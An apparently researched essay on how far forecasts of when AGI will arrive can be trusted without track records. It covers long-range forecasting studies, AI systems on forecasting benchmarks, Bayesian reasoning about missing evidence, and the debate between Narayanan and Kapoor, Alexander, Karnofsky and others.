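These better forecasters thought much the same about the more distant future as everyone else. They gave 29% by 2047 and 40% by 2097, while the others gave 30% and 42%. As in the XPT, knowing who was more accurate doesn't help in choosing between long-range estimates. The specialists' lead also depended on no nuclear war breaking out before 2007. If one had, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

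Forecasters who are accurate over short periods can also go wrong by extending their probabilities incorrectly to longer ones. Someone who thinks an event has a constant 10% chance of happening in each five-year period should give it a 41% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave a lower 25-year probability than this method implied. The nuclear specialists seemed to come closest, but Tetlock and colleagues found no significant difference between specialists and others on this measure.

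People who forecast AGI can make the same mistake. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance in the next five years and a 20% chance in the next 25 is assuming that its arrival in any given year becomes much less likely after the first five. They could have a good reason, such as expecting spending on chips to collapse. Otherwise, their 25-year forecast may be poor even if their five-year forecast is excellent.

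### Why long-range records are so scarce

Muehlhauser hoped to find a large, varied collection of scored forecasts made at least ten years in advance. He found a few attempts but couldn't learn much from any of them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Precise forecasts can also be hard to score. In 1967 someone predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Two sources give figures for checking this, but they disagree substantially, and one covers people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since as far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the people behind the best-known long-range studies nor their funders ever checked the results.

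Open Philanthropy then paid for a new study, but the study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, even when the forecaster meant something else. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

Some of the old forecasts in that study were close. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and it was about 370. But both quantities change slowly and steadily, and two successes picked from a long list don't show that the forecasts were accurate overall. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on selected examples like these, with optimists listing successes and pessimists listing failures.

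In 2022 Holden Karnofsky and Dan Luu reached different verdicts on how accurate futurists have been. Karnofsky thought the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, looked fine on the whole. Luu graded other well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that most were wrong far more often than right. The conflicting grades for Kurzweil's 2009 predictions show that such a verdict can depend heavily on who is grading.

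Kurzweil's record suggests that predictions about the more distant future are less accurate. Volunteers judged 42% of his predictions for 2009 broadly true, but about a quarter of those for 2019. The comparison is rough because the two sets covered different subjects and had different graders. Nobody has ranked a group of futurists on both short-range and long-range predictions, so we also don't know whether the same people are best at both.

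Superforecasters' records are much better, but shorter. Open Philanthropy describes an unpublished Good Judgment Project report on how often forecasters gave the correct answer more than a 50% chance. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and roughly as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods. But the data cover little more than a year, so they are also compatible with a steep fall in the second or third year.

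A larger study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, covered about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), events happened about as often as the platforms' combined forecasts implied, although forecasts on some highly consequential subjects consistently erred in one direction. The forecasts ranged from hours to years ahead, so their average accuracy can look excellent even if the longest ones were poor.

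### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might make up for some of this missing evidence. A person can carefully answer perhaps a few hundred forecasting questions a year, while a program can answer thousands, which makes it much easier to tell its skill from luck.

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. A system from Cassi AI ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, the first named system to do so. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how superforecasters would compare on newer questions.

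Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems forecast at the same time. In its summer 2026 contest, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the gap a year earlier at about 20 points. In 2026, four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

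Some of the AI systems' accuracy may come from market prices. On ForecastBench's platform questions, entrants see a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted that price unchanged. None did clearly better after a correction for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw prices, came closest. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

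Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar complaint about copying. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding fault, but Dominus's figures support its concern. An AI system could just as easily copy Metaculus's date for AGI. Nobody knows whether that date is accurate, and the copy would add no evidence, as with Ben reading Ana's newsletter.

The systems' records also consist of very short-range forecasts. All 297 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest resolved between January and May of that year, including one on how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. ForecastBench adds a new system to its main ranking after 50 days. None of the current systems existed ten years ago, so none can have a ten-year record. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes the main open problem as how far the systems' success declines on less conventional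 questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

In principle, researchers could avoid the wait by training a model only on old text. A model trained on nothing written after 1995 could forecast the following 25 years of computing, medicine and aviation, and researchers could score thousands of its answers the same day. They could also test whether the forecasting methods that worked best over one year also worked best over 25, which existing records of human forecasts are far too limited to show.

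Such a test would be easy to spoil. A few misdated documents in the training text could reveal the answers, and so could the questions, because their writers would know what had happened. For example, asking a 1995 model how many people will use social networks in 2020 reveals that social networks will matter. A failure would be hard to interpret, since there is less old text to learn from and the model might simply be weak. Even a success would come from one period of history, in which computers kept improving, so thousands of answers could depend on a few trends.

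### The XPT questions due in 2030

The XPT may provide the first proper test of whether AI forecasting skill carries over. Many of its remaining questions resolve in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. The organisers can then check whether the people who did best over the first three years also did best over eight. They also plan to repeat an earlier comparison with more data, by checking whether the best forecasters over five to eight years hold different views about long-run risks.

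Several of these questions bear on the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil. Participants forecast labour force participation in rich countries, American spending on computer research and development, and the share of the American economy in software and information services. If benchmark scores keep rising and these figures barely move, Erdil's view that the scores mean less than they seem to will look more plausible. Large changes clearly due to AI would support Lifland's view.

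The question of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists also resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts' credibility relative to the superforecasters' rises ninefold. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' relative credibility rises by only about 9% (99 ÷ 91), because both groups thought "no" was very likely.

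The results will come too late to help anyone judge a forecast of AGI in 2028. They could still help someone in 2031 choose between forecasts of 2040 and 2060, though that person would again have to assume that forecasting skill over eight years carries over to a longer period.

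## How strongly does a missing track record count against a forecast?

The lack of any scored forecast of AGI's arrival date is almost no evidence about whether experts on AI timelines exist. The unimpressive results of short-run forecasting tests are modest evidence that such experts don't exist. Neither is a reason to think AGI will come late.

### When absence is evidence

In the 1890s most geologists thought glaciers had carried boulders of foreign rock to England. Henry Howorth objected that such a huge glacier should have left a ridge of debris where it stopped, and suggested that Danish pirates had used the boulders as anchors. Thomas Sheppard replied with a remark he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell: "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Two years later Bell himself treated absence as evidence when he argued that the sea had never covered the land. It would have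 left traces all over the country, he said, and geologists had found very few.

Brewer tells this story in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* to introduce a rule that the philosopher Elliott Sober worked out in 2009. Missing evidence counts strongly against a hypothesis only if the evidence would probably have turned up had the hypothesis been true. Applying the rule means dividing the chance of finding nothing if the hypothesis is true by the chance of finding nothing if it is false. The result is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds.

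Suppose a forecasting contest has an 80% chance of revealing skilled forecasters if there are any, and a 20% chance of seeming to reveal some if there are none. If it reveals nobody, the odds that skilled forecasters exist fall to a quarter of what they were (20 ÷ 80). If the contest is so short that those chances are 5% and 4%, revealing nobody barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 0.99 (95 ÷ 96).

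Brewer thinks this account is incomplete. Certain rocks that many geologists think form only when tectonic plates collide are missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Rocks that old could easily have eroded, so by Sober's rule their absence is only weak evidence that plates weren't colliding then. Brewer argues that geologists should still treat it as evidence, because doing so pushes them to investigate whether the rocks would have survived. This is a good reason to investigate a hypothesis, but not to believe it more strongly. Similarly, assuming that nobody is an expert on AGI timelines could help people design better tests, even if they don't think the assumption is likely.

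### Unscored dates and unimpressive tests

Nobody has scored a forecast of AGI's date against an agreed outcome. This would be true in 2026 whether there were many experts on the subject or none, because people don't yet agree that there is an outcome to score. The probability of a missing track record is close to 100% in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The missing record should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of the chance that experts exist, whether that estimate was 50% or 5%.

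Forecasters can't take credit for having no failed AGI predictions if their predicted dates haven't come yet. A forecaster whose date has passed without AGI is in a worse position, as Yudkowsky is with his 2001 prediction.

Short-run tests are more informative because they could have turned out differently. In the XPT, neither the individual participants nor their combined median beat a simple extrapolation of trends. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that experts exist, meaning that some identifiable group can forecast AI progress, including the date of AGI, reliably better than other informed people. Suppose also that the chance of no group clearly beating simple trends is 40% if experts exist and 90% if they don't. After such a result, the probability that experts exist falls to (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 0.2 ÷ 0.65, which is about 31%.

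All these inputs are illustrative. The 90% is below 100% because a group with no special skill could beat the trends by luck. The 40% is harder to choose and makes a large difference to the result. The table keeps the 90% fixed and varies the other two numbers.

| Starting chance that experts exist | New chance, if experts would get this result 10% of the time | If 40% of the time | If 70% of the time |
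|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 10% | 31% | 44% |
| 80% | 31% | 64% | 76% |

The right-hand column is probably the most realistic, because the XPT had too few AI questions to reliably detect real skill. Only four of its 38 resolved questions concerned AI ability, and Ana needed about 84 independent questions before her expected lead over Ben was convincing.

How much the odds change also depends on whether skill at short-run forecasting is related to skill at forecasting AGI. If the two are unrelated, the XPT result is equally likely whether or not anyone can foresee AGI's date, and the odds stay the same. So a sceptic can't consistently dismiss good benchmark forecasts because benchmarks aren't AGI, and then cite bad ones as proof that nobody can predict AGI. Nor can an enthusiast cite the good forecasts and dismiss the bad ones for that reason.

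Some results are more encouraging, such as Metaculus beating a simple formula on 56 questions about AI. If that result was 1.5 times as likely with experts as without them, it raises the probability that experts exist from 31% to 40% (odds of 4 to 9 become 6 to 9). Someone who began undecided should therefore be somewhat doubtful that experts exist, but far from sure that they don't. AI Impacts took a similar view in 2015, when it guessed that AI predictions were less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative".

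### What the discount does to a date

Suppose a listener gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, then hears a forecaster, Ana, say 70%. The listener thinks there is a 30% chance that Ana is an expert whose figure they should adopt, and would otherwise keep their own. Their new figure is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%. If they became certain that Ana was not an expert, they would go back to 20% but would have no reason to go lower, because her lack of expertise doesn't make AGI less likely.

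If the listener instead hears only from Ben, who says 2%, and again sees a 30% chance that he is an expert, the new estimate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20%, or about 15%. The listener should discount Ben's confident denial as much as Ana's confident prediction, and doing so puts the estimate above Ben's 2%.

The right discount is probably heavier than this. Even if experts exist, a particular forecaster may not be one of them, so the chance that Ana is an expert must be lower than the chance that anybody is. If that chance is 10%, Ana would move the listener to 25% and Ben would move them to about 18%. The calculation also assumes that the listener can't learn anything from a non-expert. But Ana might mention a fact the listener didn't know, and the listener could check it and change their mind without trusting her judgement.

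A forecast of AGI in 2060 is as untested as a forecast of AGI in 2028. The later date postpones any embarrassment by decades, which can make the forecast seem safer but doesn't make it more reliable. People who decline to give a date have made no forecast to discount. But someone who says that nobody could foresee AGI is making a claim about how predictable AI is, and has no better track record to support it.

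### Is "nothing dramatic soon" a default?

A sceptic can reply that only Ana needs a track record, because she predicts something extraordinary. Ben just expects the next few years to resemble the last few, which, the sceptic says, is what anyone should expect until somebody shows otherwise.

This is a good reply over short periods, because most years don't bring a revolution, but it weakens as the period grows. If AGI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year, there is a 97% chance that it won't arrive next year, but only about a 48% chance (0.97²⁴) that it won't arrive in the next 24 years, through the end of 2050. To be 95% sure that AGI won't arrive by then, Ben has to believe that the yearly chance averages about 0.2%. He may be right, but that is a specific claim about AI, and it doesn't follow from the general observation that things tend to stay the same.

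The default forecast that "nothing dramatic" will happen also has a mixed record on AI. Forecasting no change did badly on the AI Digest's benchmarks, but people who expected little effect on GDP or employment by now have been right.

Some of the appeal of a default comes from statistics, where researchers assume that nothing interesting is happening until they have enough data to reject that assumption. Alexander, in *The phrase "no evidence" is a red flag*, calls this "a perfectly fine statistical hack" that doesn't work in real life, because people are never without evidence. Ben and Ana both know a good deal about AI, and both have to say what they conclude from it.

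Who has the burden of proof is a separate question from how likely a forecast is to be right. A jury that thinks a defendant is 60% likely to be guilty should acquit, because the prosecution has to prove its case, but the acquittal doesn't lower the probability of guilt to zero. Similarly, a government could demand more proof from people who want to restrict AI than from people who don't. That would settle what to do when neither side has proved its case, but it wouldn't make AGI less likely to arrive soon.

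### Three ways to justify a probability

The best-known argument against using untested AI probabilities comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton. The argument is about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, not about when AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic, and argue that all three fail.

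A forecaster could point to past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Those drivers form a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to a new one to help estimate its probability. People have proposed several reference classes for extinction by AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that no event has one correct reference class. But they think extinction by AI is much further from any precedent than, say, Greece leaving the euro, which forecasters could compare with other countries leaving international agreements.

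A well-tested theory could make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI will develop and how people will govern it.

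That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who is excellent at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The announcement shouldn't make anyone more worried about aliens, because there is no reason to think that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting alien landings.

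Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record could show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But on ordinary questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two would score almost identically. They estimate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million questions with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

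In the XPT, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not restrict people's freedom based on estimates that nobody can justify to a reasonable person who rejects them, though they don't want forecasters to stop publishing such numbers.

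### Probabilities without frequencies

Scott Alexander had defended such probabilities a few months earlier, in reply to people on social media. His *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a probability doesn't have to come from counting repeated events. If an engineer thinks people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050, "5%" is clearer than "very unlikely", which could also describe the chance of reaching another galaxy.

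Alexander denies that a precise number has to imply precise knowledge. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and a listener can ask how much evidence there is. He agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

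His best evidence is the forecasting team Samotsvety. A president's impeachment is a unique event, but if Samotsvety gives it a 17% chance, 17% is still a better estimate than 38%. The team is well calibrated, and an oil trader who used its numbers would make more money than one who guessed.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who says that probabilities for unique events are meaningless, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't say that. In their essay, they cite Alexander, largely agree with him, and describe their objection as empirical. The accusation that they misunderstand the basics of Bayesian reasoning, made on the podcast *Doom Debates* in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), therefore misses their point.

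The Samotsvety example also supports their side. The 17% is worth using because the team has been right about similar questions. Alexander also gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100, and asks readers to treat it exactly like any other probability estimate. The 20% expresses his opinion clearly, but nobody has shown that it has the qualities that made the 17% valuable to the oil trader.

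Alexander also says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% chance, though he adds that nobody is really so ignorant. Applied to dates, the same rule would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and also a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, leaving no chance that it arrives in between. Ignorance alone can't produce a timeline, so every forecast, including "not for a long time", depends on some knowledge or assumption about AI.

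Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that tracking a group's probability is useful even when there is no clear reference class. Metaculus users gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January, and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Newspapers in the same period were flatly contradicting one another. This is one favourable example, chosen by an employee of the platform, but it shows a forecast of an unusual event improving as evidence came in.

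Hickman also imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which they think has a 1% chance of happening. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by one in a thousand already gives one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. The inconsistency helps Hickman's case, since nobody would have noticed it if the person had said "negligible" and "unlikely".

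The same check works on timelines, and it doesn't require a track record. Suppose Ben gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2035, but says he would move to 50% if an AI system ran a company unaided for a year, and thinks there is a 20% chance of that happening by 2030. The last two estimates imply at least a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 (0.2 × 0.5), so they are inconsistent with his 5%.

### How much of the objection applies to AGI dates

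Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone has been good at predicting when AI would reach various milestones, this is evidence that they will do well in future. They object to AGI forecasts mainly because of the definitions. When they wrote, a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040 stood at 96%, with more than 1,300 forecasters. They agreed with the 96%, but only because the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought were little guide to whether AI could replace workers. They write that if they had believed machines were that likely to match human intelligence, they would have supported making the transition to AGI a global priority. So they don't rule out using an AGI forecast to guide policy if it concerns something that matters.

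The choice of reference class affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. One possible class is long-standing research goals. People have worked on AI since 1956, so the age-based calculation that gave the Riemann hypothesis an 8% chance gives AI a 24 ÷ (70 + 24), or about 26%, chance of success by the end of 2050. Another class is transformations of the whole economy. There have arguably been two in the past 10,000 years, farming and industry, which gives about a 0.5% chance of another in the next 24. Neither class is absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of about fifty. Someone who treats "nothing dramatic soon" as a neutral starting point has often chosen something like the second class.

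But forecasters of AGI dates have more evidence than these two counts. They can observe AI improving and adjust their estimates, whereas people estimating the chance of extinction have seen few relevant events. Sarma and colleagues think some inputs to timeline forecasts have predictive value, such as trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware.

The lack of a tested theory is as serious a problem for forecasts of when AGI will arrive as for forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a weak theory is the timeline method that estimates how much computing power AGI will need from how much the human brain uses. Timeline models have become more elaborate, but Sarma and colleagues say the field still lacks independent validation of the influential ones.

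The argument about tiny risks mostly doesn't apply to AGI timelines. If one forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, their scores on other questions can show whether either generally gives probabilities that are too high or too low, provided there are enough questions. The argument does apply to extreme probabilities. Ordinary track records can't show whether the chance of AGI next month is one in a thousand or one in a million, so a very confident denial is as hard to test as a claim about a rare catastrophe.

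Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk run high, because the subject attracts worried people and no results ever correct them. Timelines attract enthusiasts too, but a group that habitually expects too much from AI will eventually overestimate benchmark results and revenue, and in recent years most groups have expected too little. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, since under the log score a forecast of zero incurs an infinite penalty if the event happens. But they note in a footnote that the incentive is to report the average, so a forecaster torn between 10% and 50% for AGI by 2035 should say 30%, which is hardly an exaggeration.

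### The exchange since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their own forecast. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predicts that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They call this the "median outcome" and admit they can't be certain of it, but they give no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Their forecast has no more of a track record than Kokotajlo's, and a listener should discount it in the same way.

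In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his colleagues reply that Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of catastrophic risk for lack of a reference class or precise model, yet worry that AI will erode social trust, a risk that also lacks a precise model. This is a fair objection to the claim that a risk without a model is not worth considering, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that governments need a better justification before they restrict people's freedom. Even there, AI Futures Project asks whether rules to stop AI from entrenching discrimination would meet the same standard.

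Kapoor and Narayanan restated the narrower claim in May 2026, in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They say a government measure needs stronger justification the more it anticipates harms nobody has yet seen, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. None of these conditions is about whether AGI is near, so people could accept or reject all three whether they expect AGI by 2030 or in 2070.

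The two camps have also looked for predictions they share. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) predicts that existing benchmarks will be largely used up by 2028, and that AI will keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029 unless strong AGI arrives first. A result that both sides expect has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Their disagreement over whether AI will begin improving itself so fast that it far surpasses human abilities is more useful. AI Futures Project said in 2025 that this would happen within two to ten years. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2035, the group will have lost credibility relative to Narayanan and Kapoor.

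## How should timeline forecasts be used if no experts can be identified?

The AI Futures Project and its critics may not learn until 2035 which of them was wrong about self-improving AI. A government writing a budget or a student choosing a degree has to decide before then. They can use timeline forecasts without knowing whose is best, mainly by checking how each option would turn out if AGI arrived at different dates.

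### Karnofsky's case against waiting

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand* (2021) defends acting on timeline forecasts before experts agree about them. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. By transformative he meant powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He relied on a survey of AI researchers and several technical reports, most of them from Open Philanthropy. He said that his forecast contradicted no expert consensus but lacked the kind of supporting consensus that exists for action on climate change.

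Karnofsky thought this was because the subject has no field of experts. A forecaster of transformative AI has to compare AI systems with brains, estimate the cost of training them, judge whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year, and find out how earlier hype turned out. No job or degree covers all of that. AI researchers know part of it, but he compared relying on them alone to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also doubted that the question suits a university department. He likened it to predicting who will win the next election, which is different from political scientists' work on how governments and voters interact.

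Karnofsky sympathised with the doubts of people who want to wait for an expert consensus, but disagreed with waiting. He imagined a sceptic who finds all this too wild, suspects self-delusion and doesn't feel able to assess the arguments. The sceptic also notices that the few people having the discussion are very alike, and asks to hear about it again once hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached agreement.

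He argued that waiting could take too long. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the best available information pointed to something big, but the situation didn't fit any pattern that institutions were used to handling. Similarly, if greenhouse gas emissions had started to rise only recently and climate science didn't exist, it would be a mistake to wait decades for it to develop before cutting emissions.

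He also argued that publishing the case is the best way to find out if it is wrong. He cited Cunningham's law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues had first described their ideas to AI researchers and economists, but too vaguely for anyone to refute. They then wrote the technical reports and commissioned outside reviews, and he believed the case more strongly afterwards. If the people who could refute it think it too silly to address, they might try once it becomes influential.

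Finally, Karnofsky objected to the rule of ignoring anything that lacks a consensus. Anyone who follows it will never be among the first to act on an important problem. If everyone followed it, no new idea could gain acceptance, even a true one. He accepted some risk of self-delusion in exchange for "doing the right thing when it counts most".

The argument about time has held up well. Someone who decided in 2021 to wait for a consensus would still be waiting, and most forecast dates have moved much closer. The appeal to Cunningham's law is weaker, because reviewers can't check a date and an influential idea attracts followers as well as critics. The objection to the sceptic's rule shows that a lack of consensus isn't enough reason to dismiss a claim, but people predicting other upheavals could use the same objection. Karnofsky's safeguard is that people should look hard for flaws first,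 but the sceptic has already said they can't do that.

### What the red team found

In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Grilo and Holm (2022) looked for faults in Karnofsky's essay and concluded that its forecasts were reasonable given the reports they were based on. Their main complaint was that he didn't say how he had combined those reports.

The forecast depends on how the sources are weighted. Three of Karnofsky's sources gave probabilities by year. In his summary, the survey of AI researchers gives about a 50% chance by 2060. Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which uses the size of the human brain to estimate the computation needed for training, gives perhaps 53%. The third report, based on little more than how long and how hard people had been trying to build such AI, gives 13%. A plain average of the three is about 39%, compared with Karnofsky's 50%. Grilo and Holm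 calculated weights of 30%, 65% and 5%, respectively, which bring the average back to about 50%. But their method gives more weight to narrower distributions, which express more certainty, so it isn't an obvious way to choose weights when nobody has a track record.

Grilo and Holm also wanted a clearer definition of transformative AI. They pointed out that six of the nine pieces Karnofsky cited came from the organisation he helped to run, and asked whether he had missed Chinese research because of the language barrier.

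They raised a danger Karnofsky hadn't discussed, which is that forecasts that AGI is close might make companies and governments race to build it first and spend less on safety. They thought his essay was unlikely to have this effect, because its median of 2060 was later than Metaculus's 2055 on the day he published. The worry applies more to people who now publish dates in the 2020s.

Grilo and Holm's critique also has limits. They checked who had reviewed the technical reports but not what the reviewers wrote, and they left Karnofsky's three arguments for acting early largely unexamined.

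### How much of the gap has closed

Karnofsky hoped that a proper field would develop, and parts of one now exist. LEAP surveys its panel every month and had reached its tenth round when the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Epoch AI collects benchmark results, including ForecastBench's, and tracks computing power and the cost of training. Karnofsky had none of this in 2021, and METR had not yet begun to publish its time horizons.

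Sarma and colleagues find that the field still has few independent models and few people building them. Nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, look for coding errors in them or test how much their results depend on each assumption. The companies using AI to automate AI research own the most informative data on how far that automation has gone.

Some of the measuring also depends on those companies. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems weren't told, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. A sceptic could reasonably want a test that the company hadn't seen, though none of this shows that the score was wrong.

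LEAP's hundreds of panellists also don't quite meet the request of Karnofsky's sceptic, because they answer the same questions but don't spend their careers looking for mistakes in one another's work.

### Averaging and weighting the groups

The simplest policy for someone who can't identify the best forecasters is to average all the forecasts. In the XPT, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

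Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Both the experts and the superforecasters in that tournament underestimated all four AI results, so any average of their forecasts would have too. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that it did so within months.

It also matters whether people average dates or probabilities. Suppose Ana is sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 and Ben is sure of 2060. The average of their dates is 2044, which both of them would reject. Averaging their probabilities gives 2028 and 2060 a 50% chance each, which at least includes both possibilities.

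Giving better forecasters more weight can help a great deal when track records identify them. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of the ten best AI systems almost matched the professional forecasters, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 systems scored about 12 points per question worse than the professionals.

No such record exists for AGI dates, so forecasts have to be weighted by judgement. 80,000 Hours puts some weight on each of five groups: company leaders, published AI researchers, Metaculus users, the XPT's superforecasters and Samotsvety. Their dates for a 25% chance of AGI range from 2026 for the company leaders to 2047 for the XPT's superforecasters. 80,000 Hours concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts expect it to take much longer.

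That conclusion is vague, but a more precise one would depend heavily on the weights. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more. They describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI performance on benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Metaculus users and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, and superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This is a reason to give superforecasters less weight on benchmarks, and a weaker reason to give them less weight on AGI.

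The five groups' opinions are also not independent. Samotsvety's members, like Metaculus users, tend to be unusually interested in AI, so giving each group full weight may count one outlook twice.

The review compares the situation to boarding a plane that 30% of experts say will explode. The experts' disagreement would not justify boarding. The analogy is a good answer to people who treat disagreement as permission to do nothing, but refusing to board is easy partly because missing a flight is a small loss. When a precaution requires a large sacrifice, it matters a lot whether the right figure is 30% or 3%.

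### Judging the models instead of the people

The 80,000 Hours review mostly favors setting the groups aside and working through the arguments. The advantage is that readers can see a model's assumptions. A reader who can't judge a forecast date may still be able to check whether spending on chips has grown as the model predicted.

A careful model can still leave the date almost as uncertain as before. Cotra's best guess from the biological anchors model was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Grilo and Holm quote her as saying that anything from about 2% to 45% could be defensible, and that the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2090. Sarma and colleagues point out that the calculation may largely fail to persuade someone who starts with a different view of how much of the brain's activity matters.

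Models are more useful for finding out why forecasts disagree. If two models differ by thirty years because one assumes that AI needs a new kind of design, people can watch for evidence of whether it does. Sarma and colleagues suggest publishing the assumptions of the leading models side by side, which would also help readers notice when two models agree only because one borrowed its numbers from the other.

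### Holding a wide distribution

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than early or late ones. Informed people disagree by decades, so anyone confident in a narrow range must assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Many forecasters known for one date are also much less certain than that date suggests. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050.

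Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away.

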